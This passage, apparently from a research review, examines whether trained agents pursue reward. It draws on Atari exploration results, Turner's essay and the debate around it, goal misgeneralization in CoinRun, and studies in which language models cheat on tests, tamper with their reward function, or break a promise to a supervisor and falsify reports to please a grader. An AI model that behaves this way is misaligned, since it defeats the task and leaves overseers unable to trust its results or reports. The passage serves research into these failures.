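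Attributing a low score to a lack of knowledge can be misleading. The same model's scores differed by 37 points between two tests, even though its weights, and therefore its prior knowledge, were the same in both. The harness handled its context differently, which presumably affected how well the model could use what it had learned during play.

The high scores also show that language-model agents can explore a game successfully without having read about it. They may still have learned general habits from other games and puzzles, such as testing what each button does or looking for a key when they see a lock. The scores alone cannot show how much of this came from pretraining and how much from later training on similar tasks.

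### What prior knowledge leaves unfound

Prior knowledge helps most when a reward is far away but the steps towards it make sense to someone who knows the game or others like it. In Pokémon, for example, a random player would need an enormous number of attempts to visit the right people and places in the right order, but a guide can list them on one page. Knowledge should also help with some deceptive rewards. A model that has read about Pitfall's treasures has a reason to keep going after losing points to a rolling log. This prediction still needs to be tested in Pitfall.

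Rewards that depend on exact inputs are harder to get. The guide to the flagpole glitch in Super Mario Bros. lists what to press on each frame, but an agent that acts from screenshots every few frames cannot follow it. In an offline setting, the agent could enter the inputs exactly, but it would still have to adapt them to Mario's position. An agent that knows the glitch exists knows where to search, which may save it most of the work, but it still needs many trials.

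An undiscovered glitch cannot be in the training data. SpeedrunBench reports no new glitch from any agent, even in the runs with many trials. The players who found a way to run their own instructions in Super Mario Bros. had studied the game's code and worked on the problem for about a year. Most SpeedrunBench agents had 200 turns and were trying to finish a level faster, so their failure to find something similar is weak evidence of what a language model could do with the same code and time.

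Agents can also miss a shortcut that people already know. The record on SpeedrunBench's Mario Kart 64 track uses one that skips most of the course. Every model started from a completed run without the shortcut, and none added it. The race times alone don't show whether the models didn't know about the shortcut, couldn't perform it, or stayed too close to the run they were given.

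## Whether unfound reward counts against calling trained agents reward maximizers

Textbooks usually define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. Yet PPO stopped at 2,497 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where other trained networks have averaged more than 1.7 million. Whether this gap counts against calling the PPO agent a reward maximizer depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three different claims:

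- The policy is optimal, so no other policy has a higher return.
- The policy takes whatever reward it knows how to get.
- The policy aims at reward. It represents reward in some form and picks actions because it expects them to bring reward.

### How the claims come apart

In the corridor with thirty choices, an agent that has learned to press the lit button may do so all the way to the prize. Its policy is then optimal, although nothing in its network need represent the prize. Another agent takes the 0.1 exit at the first position because none of its episodes reached the end. It takes the reward it has found, but its policy is far from optimal. A planner that works out which action will bring the most reward, but has no information about the prize, takes the same exit. The planner aims at reward and the second agent leaves by habit, but an observer could not tell them apart.

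Unfound reward refutes the claim that trained policies are optimal. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues' networks score far higher than the agent that stopped at 2,497 points, though both play from the screen, face sticky actions and learn with PPO. So a far better policy of the same general kind exists. The claim also fails for clipped and discounted reward. After clipping, every further key or door still adds 1, and even a heavily discounted reward is worth more than none. In Pitfall, the human record includes every treasure and apparently no lost points, so playing that way would earn more clipped reward than standing still.

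A single case of unfound reward disproves the general claim that training produces optimal policies. Some policies still come close in particular games. For example, Go-Explore's best networks collect about 92% of the points in Pitfall.

Unfound rewards don't count against the claim that a policy takes the reward it knows how to get, because the agent never knew about them. Evidence against this claim has to come from rewards that agents did find. For example, Never Give Up's exploratory policy reached the later points of Montezuma's Revenge in some episodes, but its points-only policy still failed to learn from them. However, one lucky episode hardly shows that an agent knows how to get a reward. But if "knows how" just means "does it reliably", the claim is trivially true of every agent. Testing it requires some evidence of knowledge other than the agent's usual behaviour.

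Unfound reward also doesn't show whether a policy aims at reward, since a policy could aim at reward without knowing where to find it. These conclusions follow from the definitions and the game scores, and none of the authors discussed below draws them from missed treasure.

People often switch between meanings of "maximizing reward". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, says that the method maximizes reward, then describes a model that does not. The model can earn reward for correct answers and for putting its answers in a box. The problems are too hard for it, so it learns only to box its answers. Its format reward rises to 1 while its accuracy stays near zero. The guide says the model did "precisely what you rewarded", but the designers rewarded correct answers too. The example supports the modest claim that a model learns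 to earn the rewards it can get.

### Turner's argument

The best-known case against the idea that trained agents aim at reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A human reward optimizer would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

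The argument has five main premises:

1. Reward acts on the agent by changing its network. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and nothing in that process requires the network to think about reward.
2. Each change builds on what the network was already computing. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can was probably computing where the trash was, so training strengthens that. It would strengthen reward-seeking only if the robot had already been choosing actions for the sake of reward.
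3. Selection for high reward is also selection for everything that reliably goes with it. If the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that head for reward.
4. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not apply to real agents, because real agents do not explore everything.
5. An agent that is clever enough to understand its own training will already care about other things. It will see that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, and so it will leave the button alone.

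Turner concludes that reward will probably not be the main thing such agents value. He expects them to have weaker, secondary values related to reward, as some people do.

The first premise is the firmest, because it describes what the update rules do. Even so, Turner corrected his wording in November 2022. He had originally written that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before a reward, which is not true in general. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn without a model that predicts the results of their actions.

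The second premise is a conjecture about what goes on inside networks, and Turner says he is not certain of it. He defends it by asking why a robot that works in a blue room would not learn to put trash away for the sake of blue walls. Anyone who expects the robot to seek reward has to explain why it would be more likely to learn to pursue reward than blue walls.

For the third premise, Turner points to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. This example shows that selecting for something need not produce agents that aim at it, but it doesn't rule out that selecting for reward would produce agents that aim at reward. Turner acknowledges this when he calls the selection argument too weak to settle the matter by itself.

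### The part that exploration plays

The fourth premise depends mostly on exploration. Turner asks what it would mean if the theorems did apply, using the example of value iteration, which keeps a table of every state and repeatedly passes value from each state to its neighbours. If drugs on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, that value eventually spreads back through the table to the agent's current state, and the policy then directs the agent to go and get them. "If reward is guaranteed to become your optimization target," he writes, the learning algorithm can force you to become an addict.

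A real agent has no such table. It learns from the states it visits, and Turner notes that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. On this account, seizing control of the reward signal is another unfound reward, because it would yield more reward than anything else but ordinary training never brings the agent close to doing it.

Atari agents are a harmless example of the same thing, though the essay does not mention them. A treasure 14 rooms away had no effect on the agents that never reached it. This supports the fourth premise, but a conclusion about what agents value also needs the other premises. Ordinary rewarded episodes might teach an agent to aim at reward even if it never finds the largest reward.

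Turner's answer to a related question shows that whether an agent learns to seek reward depends heavily on what it does while exploring. If the agent pressed the reward button by accident early in training, the next updates would make it more likely to press the button again. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. In the discussion under the essay, he says that an agent forced to take control of its reward would come to seek that control.

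In the same discussion he describes an agent that avoids a reward on purpose. It has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would lead to updates that make it seek blueberries in future. Since it cares about raspberries, it never enters the maze. Jacob Cannell, another participant, replies that an agent able to predict those updates could also predict the reward behind them, and would get the blueberry. They disagree about whether the agent plans according to the values it has already learned or the reward it predicts.

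The game results can't settle this question. Agents in Pitfall stand still because they lost points when they moved, which requires no foresight about their own training. Their missed treasure shows that an agent can fail to find a reward, but it isn't evidence that an agent would turn one down.

### A reward outside the first room

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) is the only work in this debate that argues from a hard-exploration game, though it starts from the question of what an earlier result about optimal policies means for trained agents, which are not optimal. In that earlier result, from 2021, Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, the optimal policy stays alive and keeps its options open, which they call seeking power. The 2022 paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability.

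A training process is retargetable if changing the reward function can change what its trained policies do. In Pac-Man, for example, the player might have to choose between running into a ghost, eating an apple and eating a cherry. If these are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, an agent that gets the most points runs into the ghost. Swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit makes the agent eat that fruit and survive. The agent survives under four of the six ways to assign the three values.

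Formally, let θ stand for the reward function and P(A | θ) for the probability that a policy trained on it ends up with an outcome in the set A. The process is retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ of the reward values such that

P(A | θ) > P(B | θ) implies P(A | φ·θ) < P(B | φ·θ)

for every θ. If this holds, then among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements each do the job, without ever producing the same reward function twice, B wins at least n times as often as A. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever the points, is not retargetable. An agent that picks at random counts as retargetable for a trivial reason, since it ends up with a fruit two times in three under every reward function.

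In Montezuma's Revenge, A is the set of screens the player can see without leaving the first room, and B is the set that requires leaving it. B is far larger because it includes more rooms, scores and combinations of items. Turner and Tadepalli begin with an imaginary agent that finds the best possible screen 1,000 steps into the game. Under most reward functions that screen is in B, so the agent leaves the room.

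Real agents have to learn how to leave the first room. Suppose the designers set a value for each of the game's four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) and reward the agent at the end of an episode for what it is carrying. According to Turner and Tadepalli, DQN cannot find its way out of the first room. Giving the sword a very high value would therefore change nothing, because a reward that lies entirely outside the room cannot affect what the agent learns. The two copies of a game that differ only in one uncollected reward illustrate the same point.

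The next algorithm can explore three more rooms and reach a sword. If a key is worth more than a sword, its agent may stay in the first room with the key. If the designers swap the two values, the agent leaves to get the sword. The example works best if the agent has to choose between them. The paper's list of outcomes also includes holding both, and an agent that could do so would leave the room whenever both items have positive value.

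The description of DQN is slightly too strong. In the 2016 experiment that logged Joe's location, DQN without a bonus did enter a second room, which weakens the claim that nothing outside the first room can affect the policy. The formal condition still fits, because it compares what trained policies usually do, and DQN's policies usually stay in the first room.

### Better exploration and the reward function

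On this view, better exploration makes trained policies follow the reward function more closely. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a reward of 1 for the starting position and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable method learns to stay put, which is optimal. If the reward is at the end of the game instead, a method that explores poorly stays near the start, while one that explores well learns to finish the game.

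They expect Go-Explore to be very retargetable, and its design supports this expectation. Its archive keeps routes to places that earn nothing, so when the designers change the value of an item, the archive may already contain a route to it. DQN explores mostly around what its current estimates favour, so it has little experience to draw on if the valuable items are elsewhere. But they didn't run either method with altered item values. They based the comparison on the two methods' results with the ordinary score, and they describe their more general idea, that impressive algorithms are more retargetable, as speculation.

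Unfound reward becomes a weaker argument as training improves. After Never Give Up, the treasure that earlier agents had missed in Pitfall was weaker evidence that training does not produce optimal policies, and after Go-Explore it was very little evidence. Turner and Tadepalli warn about the same trend. They suggest that today's agents pose little danger because they cannot learn the long sequences of actions needed to seek power, and that better training may remove this limit.

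However, a policy that follows the reward function closely need not aim at reward. Retargeting the training process means training a new policy on the new reward values. A policy that has finished training may ignore the change and keep collecting keys when only swords are rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's essay on this point, and say that they use "reward function" loosely when they describe a trained agent's goals. They also speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into a capable agent. If they are right, designers could steer an agent through its reward even though the agent never pursued reward itself.

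### Maximizers that do not know enough

Missing a reward is poor evidence about an agent's aims, because a maximizer with limited knowledge misses whatever it has never seen or worked out. Speedrunners of Super Mario Bros. played without the flagpole glitch for about three decades, but they were clearly trying to save time, since they practised helpful tricks when they learned of them.

The same holds for a computer program that is clearly a maximizer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the best possible answer has a one in a billion chance of appearing in each sample, a program that samples 1,000 answers finds it about once in a million runs. An exhaustive search would find the best option in principle, but even the route to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge is far too long to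 find that way.

The comparison with speedrunners is weak in one respect, because they looked for shortcuts they suspected existed and PPO doesn't. An agent trying to maximize its reward over all of its training would have reason to look. In the diver's grid, the chest is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and opening it once gives an average reward of −0.01, so an agent that considers one episode at a time never opens it. But an agent that has ten episodes and goes back only after finding a treasure can expect about 4.4 points in total.

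Failing to explore is therefore some evidence about an agent's aims. PPO and DQN do not act as if they were maximizing reward over all of training. They may still be maximizing the reward they expect from the current episode, and an agent that did this perfectly would also miss the treasure.

### When reward and task already differ

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the most detailed objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He distinguishes two reasons why training might fail to produce an agent that aims at reward. One is exploration difficulty, where the agent never has the experiences that would teach it to aim at reward. The other is optimization difficulty, where the agent has those experiences but gradient descent, which moves in small steps, gives it a different aim.

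Christiano doubts that exploration is the obstacle, because in ordinary training reward does not always match task completion unless designers take extraordinary care. For example, a person might reward a cleaning robot after looking at the room through a camera, with the trash can out of view in 2% of rooms. A robot that simply puts the trash away gets no reward in those rooms, even though it has done the work properly, while one that works out what the person can see and first moves the can into view can earn reward in every room. Such rooms come up regularly, so the robot can learn the difference without finding a hidden button. Christiano therefore expects training to favour policies that predict reward, at least in systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world.

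If Christiano is right, unfound treasure has little bearing on whether agents come to aim at reward, because missing it is a failure of exploration. Never Give Up's points-only policy failed to learn from examples it already had, which is closer to what he means by optimization difficulty.

Turner replied that his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own training. Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, also thinks that incomplete exploration matters. Early in training, reward usually coincides with completing the task, so an agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. An agent that mostly wants to complete the task, and understands its situation, might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. But Byrnes would conclude only that agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

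Lukas Finnveden replied that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward departs from the task only in rare and drastic situations, such as an AI taking control of its own reward. It is less plausible if small departures turn up all the time, since an agent could then always do slightly better by thinking about what earns reward. Byrnes answered that other features of training may favour a policy that earns slightly less. How often the departures occur is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a game with an exact score and a task that people grade.

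### Agents that plan or keep track of reward

Turner restricted his essay to methods that learn without a model of the environment. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, especially those that plan. The simplest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, but no computer could run it, and he doubts that practical training leads towards anything similar.

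Programs that look ahead in games are harder to classify. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that tree search maximizes reward directly, and that programs in the style of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, combine this search with learned rules of thumb. Turner accepts much of the comment, but he has argued elsewhere that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, does not optimize reward when taken as a whole system. AlphaZero usually stops searching a line of play long before the end of the game and uses its network to estimate how good the position is, so most of the time it is maximizing a learned estimate of reward.

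How much reward a planner misses depends on how far it searches and what its value estimate has learned. If the estimate was formed on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the planner will assign no value to the second level unless its search reaches it. A planner with the full rules and scoring, and unlimited time, would find all the reward.

Branwen also objects that the restriction to simple training methods doesn't help, because a simple method can train an agent that does something cleverer. In an example he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, a network learns by REINFORCE to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If the designers swap the levers, the network keeps choosing left until further training corrects it. But if they give a network a memory, feed it the rewards it has received and train it through many swaps, it learns to detect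 them. After a swap, it fails about five times and then changes levers, even though its weights are now fixed.

Switching after five failures makes sense as a judgement about evidence. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds are 500 to 1 against a recent swap. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. After four failures the odds are still 500 to 256 against a swap, so staying is better, but a fifth makes them 1,024 to 500 in favour of one, so switching is better.

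Unlike DQN's network, this one takes reward as an input and can keep track of it. Never Give Up's network could in principle learn to do the same. Branwen admits that a single line of code, such as "switch after too many failures", could do the job of the network with the memory. That network's behaviour alone therefore does not show that it represents reward in any rich sense.

Unfound reward does not help to tell the two networks apart either. Only one of them follows the reward when the levers change places. But if the room had a third lever that gave a million points, and neither network had pulled it in training, both would probably ignore it.

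### Who does the maximizing

One contributor to the debate accepts a narrower form of Turner's main point, that running a trained policy does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. He then points out that the researchers clearly are trying to produce high scores. They design methods, compare results and keep the methods that work, while also caring about the cost of training and how many different tasks a method can handle.

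The history of Montezuma's Revenge fits this description well. The researchers, not the agents, carried knowledge of the unfound rewards from one method to the next, because they knew the human scores and had seen the map.

Researchers can only search for rewards they know about, and the Q*bert glitch surprised everyone involved. Their efforts also don't show what any single policy aims at. Similarly, a breeder who selects dogs for speed wants fast dogs, but the dogs may just enjoy running. Still, the objection is right that the rewards one agent misses under one method are a poor guide to what the field will miss a few years later.

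### Reward hacking and Turner's second look

Language models now often cheat on tasks, for instance by writing a test's expected outputs into their program instead of solving the problem. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay, and he replied in a late 2025 post that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system meets the task's scoring criteria in a way the designers did not intend. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. The essay was about reward optimization, but Turner sees almost only specification gaming in practice.

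Under this division, the game exploits are specification gaming. The CoastRunners boat going in circles and the Q*bert agent on the blinking platforms both collect points that the game awards. Neither case shows whether the agent would choose a higher number over the points themselves. According to Turner, a model's written reasoning does not settle this either. A model that writes about doing something "to get higher reward" may be using the word loosely, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

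Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. One of his old arguments was that an agent learns about its own reward too late for reward to become its main goal. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. They may also have learned that clever AI systems always want reward, and behave accordingly. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he has published conditions under which he would consider himself wrong.

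This concession weakens the exploration premise, especially for language models. A model that has read how training works could think of tampering with its reward without ever having done it, just as a model that has read a game's walkthrough may know where the treasure is without having found it.

Readers of the later post disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thinks that recent models do want to solve the task, in a sense closer to how it is scored than to what people intended, and that this weaker tendency could become dangerous for similar reasons. Another asks why it matters whether a model would overwrite its reward, since a deployed model may have no reward signal. Others reply that a model might keep learning after release, and that designers who expected a true reward optimizer would work harder to secure the reward itself.

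They also found cases that are hard to classify. One model, told to make a program run faster, altered the timer so that it read zero. A reader called this an attack on the reward. Another replied that the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera would, so altering it is still specification gaming.

Games contain a similar borderline case. The exploit that lets players run their own instructions in Super Mario Bros. can change the console's memory, where the game keeps its score. An agent trained on the score could presumably use the exploit to set the score to any number. But an agent learning by trial and error would first have to find the exploit, which took experts about a year to work out, so it would almost certainly never find this reward either.

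## Tests that separate not knowing of a reward from not pursuing it

An agent can miss a reward because it doesn't know about it, because it lacks the skill to reach it, or because it is indifferent and would leave the reward alone even if it knew about it and could reach it. The score is the same in every case. Ordinary agents finish Pitfall without a treasure, and we can't tell from their scores whether they would pick up one they were standing next to.

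To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to make sure the agent knows about the reward and can reach it, then see what it does. They can start a game-playing agent next to the reward or move the reward into its path. With a language model, they can also change what the model believes will earn reward.

### Starting beside the treasure

Montezuma's Revenge suits such a test because the emulator can load a saved game with Panama Joe anywhere in the labyrinth. Suppose we test the PPO agent that averaged 2,497 points. It must have learned to collect the first key, since Joe needs a key to leave the first room. We stop training and start the agent in a room it never entered, two steps from a key with nothing in the way. We should create the saved game by walking Joe to that spot, because the network's input includes the last few screen images. PPO samples its moves at random, so the agent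 needs several hundred attempts of a few seconds each.

The result means little without two comparisons. In one, we erase the key from the game's memory and count how often Joe crosses the same spot anyway. In the other, we put a skull in his way and see whether the agent still avoids it in unfamiliar surroundings. The possible reasons for missing the key lead to different predictions:

| Why the agent missed the key | With the key there | With the key erased | With a skull in the way |
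|---|---|---|---|
| It goes for keys but never got to this room | Joe nearly always takes it | Joe crosses the spot only by chance | The agent avoids the skull |
| It can't play in unfamiliar rooms | Joe seldom takes it | Joe seldom crosses the spot | The agent often runs into the skull |
| It is indifferent to keys in new places | Joe takes it only by chance | Joe crosses the spot equally often | The agent avoids the skull |

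If Joe crosses the spot in 30% of attempts without the key and in 90% with it, the agent is going for the key. If the figure is 30% in both cases and the agent avoids the skull, the key makes no difference to its moves.

That second result could still arise because the agent is indifferent to the key or because its network fails to pick the key out against a new background. One check is to train a small separate classifier to detect, from the network's internal activity, when a key is on the screen. If the classifier fails, the agent probably doesn't recognize the key, so we can't call it indifferent. If it succeeds, the network carries the information, though the policy may not use it.

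The kind of treasure also matters. An agent that has never picked up a sword has had no chance to learn that swords earn points, so walking past one isn't evidence that it doesn't want points. The test would be nearly useless in Pitfall for the same reason. Ordinary agents would probably stand still beside a treasure there, but so might a player who wanted points and didn't know the rules.

Taking the key wouldn't show that the agent aims at reward either, because it may have a habit of approaching keys. To test for that, we would have to make keys subtract points, tell the agent, and see whether it stops collecting them. This PPO network can learn of the change only through more training.

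No one seems to have published this test for Montezuma's Revenge. The most similar criterion, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), is whether an agent would behave differently if a given outcome were already guaranteed. An agent that runs to the end of a level to get a coin should stop running there if the coin is right in front of it. If it still runs to the end, it did not intend to get the coin.

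### Why retraining does not answer the question

Retraining a network on demonstrations changes its weights, so a network that then collects a reward has a different policy from the earlier agent that missed it. Its success therefore does not show that the earlier agent would have taken the reward if it had known about it.

We would also expect retraining to succeed whatever the reason the agent originally missed the reward. Retraining can inform an agent that didn't know about the reward, teach the moves to one that lacked them, and give an indifferent one a new habit. Salimans and Chen started their agent right in front of the first key, much as in the treasure test, but they updated its network on the results. Only a policy's behavior before the first update can show what it was already inclined to do. When such methods succeed, we have strong evidence that the earlier training method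 was at fault, but almost none about what the earlier policy was inclined to pursue.

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the reward instead of the agent. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

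Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the agent without further training. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

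The agent had collected the coin repeatedly in training, so it had already found this reward. It could also move through the new levels competently, so the remaining explanation seems to be that it was indifferent to the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without pursuing it. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points plausibly come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

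Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison, how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.70% with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. Their agent worked out two possible goals from images of the new levels, a person picked the right one, and the agent then trained on it. This again shows what a different training method can do, but not why the original agent ran past the coin.

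### Whether the agent recognized the coin

The main objection to calling the agent indifferent is that its network may never have learned to recognize the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end wall, so the network could earn full reward without detecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". In that case, the agent missed the coin through a kind of ignorance, even though it had collected thousands of coins in training.

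The critic is the part of the network that predicts the return during PPO training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This could happen because the network doesn't detect the coin, or because it detects the coin but has learned that the wall is a better predictor. Maps of which pixels affected the prediction highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but did not rule out some influence from the coin.

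Another of their experiments doesn't depend on recognizing the coin. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. An agent that chose its moves to get the most reward by its own estimate would have stopped at the wall or turned back. PPO uses the critic only during training, so the agent's moves don't have to agree with the critic's predictions afterwards. For this agent, the result is better evidence against aiming at reward than the missed coins are.

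Agents learn to go for the coin if its position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agents went for coins throughout the level. Networks of this type can therefore learn to recognize a coin in a new place. But these agents were trained differently, so their success doesn't show whether the original network recognized the coin when it was moved.

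The way an agent detects a goal can easily be mistaken for a preference, as a maze experiment shows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it cared more about colour than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents also chose between a green line and a red one. This choice did not involve shape, but it correlated clearly with their choice between the gem and the red line. An agent's apparent preference for shape came from the colour channel that its network happened to use to detect the goal.

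Keys and Chests, also by Langosco and colleagues, is a better case of a learned goal that differs from the reward. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so the number of keys limited the reward, but this ratio was reversed in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

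This agent had opened many chests and could still open them. Chests had appeared all over the training mazes, so failure to recognize them is a less plausible explanation here than in CoinRun. The agent may have mostly run into chests while looking for keys. Either way, it put off available reward to collect useless keys, which fits poorly with the claim that policies take whatever reward they know how to get.

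Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the difference between lacking skill and pursuing the wrong goal. They compared two explanations for a path through a grid: an agent was heading for a particular square, or a simple device was reacting only to the type of cell it faced. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 when the path led directly to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 when it wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The paths were scripted, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also can't distinguish an agent that prefers the old position from one that doesn't notice the goal has moved.

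### Models that could change their own reward

A language model can learn of a reward by reading about it, without ever having received it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic tried to lead a version of its model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. According to Turner, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was obviously broken. He says this supports his prediction that such systems do not care about tampering with their reward.

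The eight cases show that the model could tamper with its reward function at least occasionally. The cases where it didn't are harder to interpret. The model may have identified the opportunity and not taken it, or it may rarely have identified the reward function as something it could change. Its other training may also have discouraged tampering strongly enough to outweigh any tendency to pursue reward. Indifference to reward is a reasonable explanation for such a low rate, but to establish it we would need to know how often the model identified tampering as a way to get more reward. Turner himself notes that the experiment covers only tampering, and that a system might choose its actions to get reward without changing the reward function.

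More recent models often exploit the way a task is scored. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

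These cases are good evidence of knowledge and ability, since the model had to find the weakness and use it, but they are weaker evidence of motive. METR says that its testing focused on capabilities, and that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate. A model that pursues a high score could behave this way, but so could one that has learned a habit of taking shortcuts or misjudges what a task allows.

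The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the behavior here is what Turner calls specification gaming, not tampering with the reward function. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from the two rates whether models have become more inclined to pursue reward.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do, because when a model takes a shortcut, nobody learns whether it could have done the task properly. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, but more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

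### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, came much closer to testing motive directly. It starts from the problem that a model trying to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its output, usually behaves just like one trying to do what its developers want. The two behave differently only when the output that would score highest isn't what the developers want.

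Simply telling the model about such a conflict in its instructions can fail, because the model may suspect a test. In one example, a model appeared loyal to the users because it sided with them, but its stated reason was that it expected the graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. They made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain programming style and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. If f is the style and R is how often a copy uses it, the effect of the grader is

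Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader more than the users. Setting the two against each other is essential. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model could adopt the style because it assumed that users shared it.

The method was checked on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for each. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, possibly because that training had not worked well.

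They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete the work only by breaking the promise. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

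| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the change of belief roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise. In the late version, it multiplies them by about 68 (a Δ of 4.2). Inability can't explain this difference, because the late version could evidently both keep the promise and break it. The test changed its belief about who wanted what. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task, which involved falsifying reports. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's average influence on style grew during training, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change.

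Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to tamper with the tests. When the grader's preferred style changed, the original model's use of that style shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than those methods.

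The method shares a weakness with retraining on demonstrations, because both change the model's weights. Højmark and colleagues reduce the problem by describing only what graders and others prefer, never how a model responds, so the documents give the model no examples of pleasing a grader to copy. They still have to assume that training on the documents changed nothing else that matters, and they did not compare the models broadly before and after. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family. If the method finds no effect in some other model, the documents may have failed to change that model's beliefs in a way that affects its work.

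### Knowing about a grader and acting for its approval

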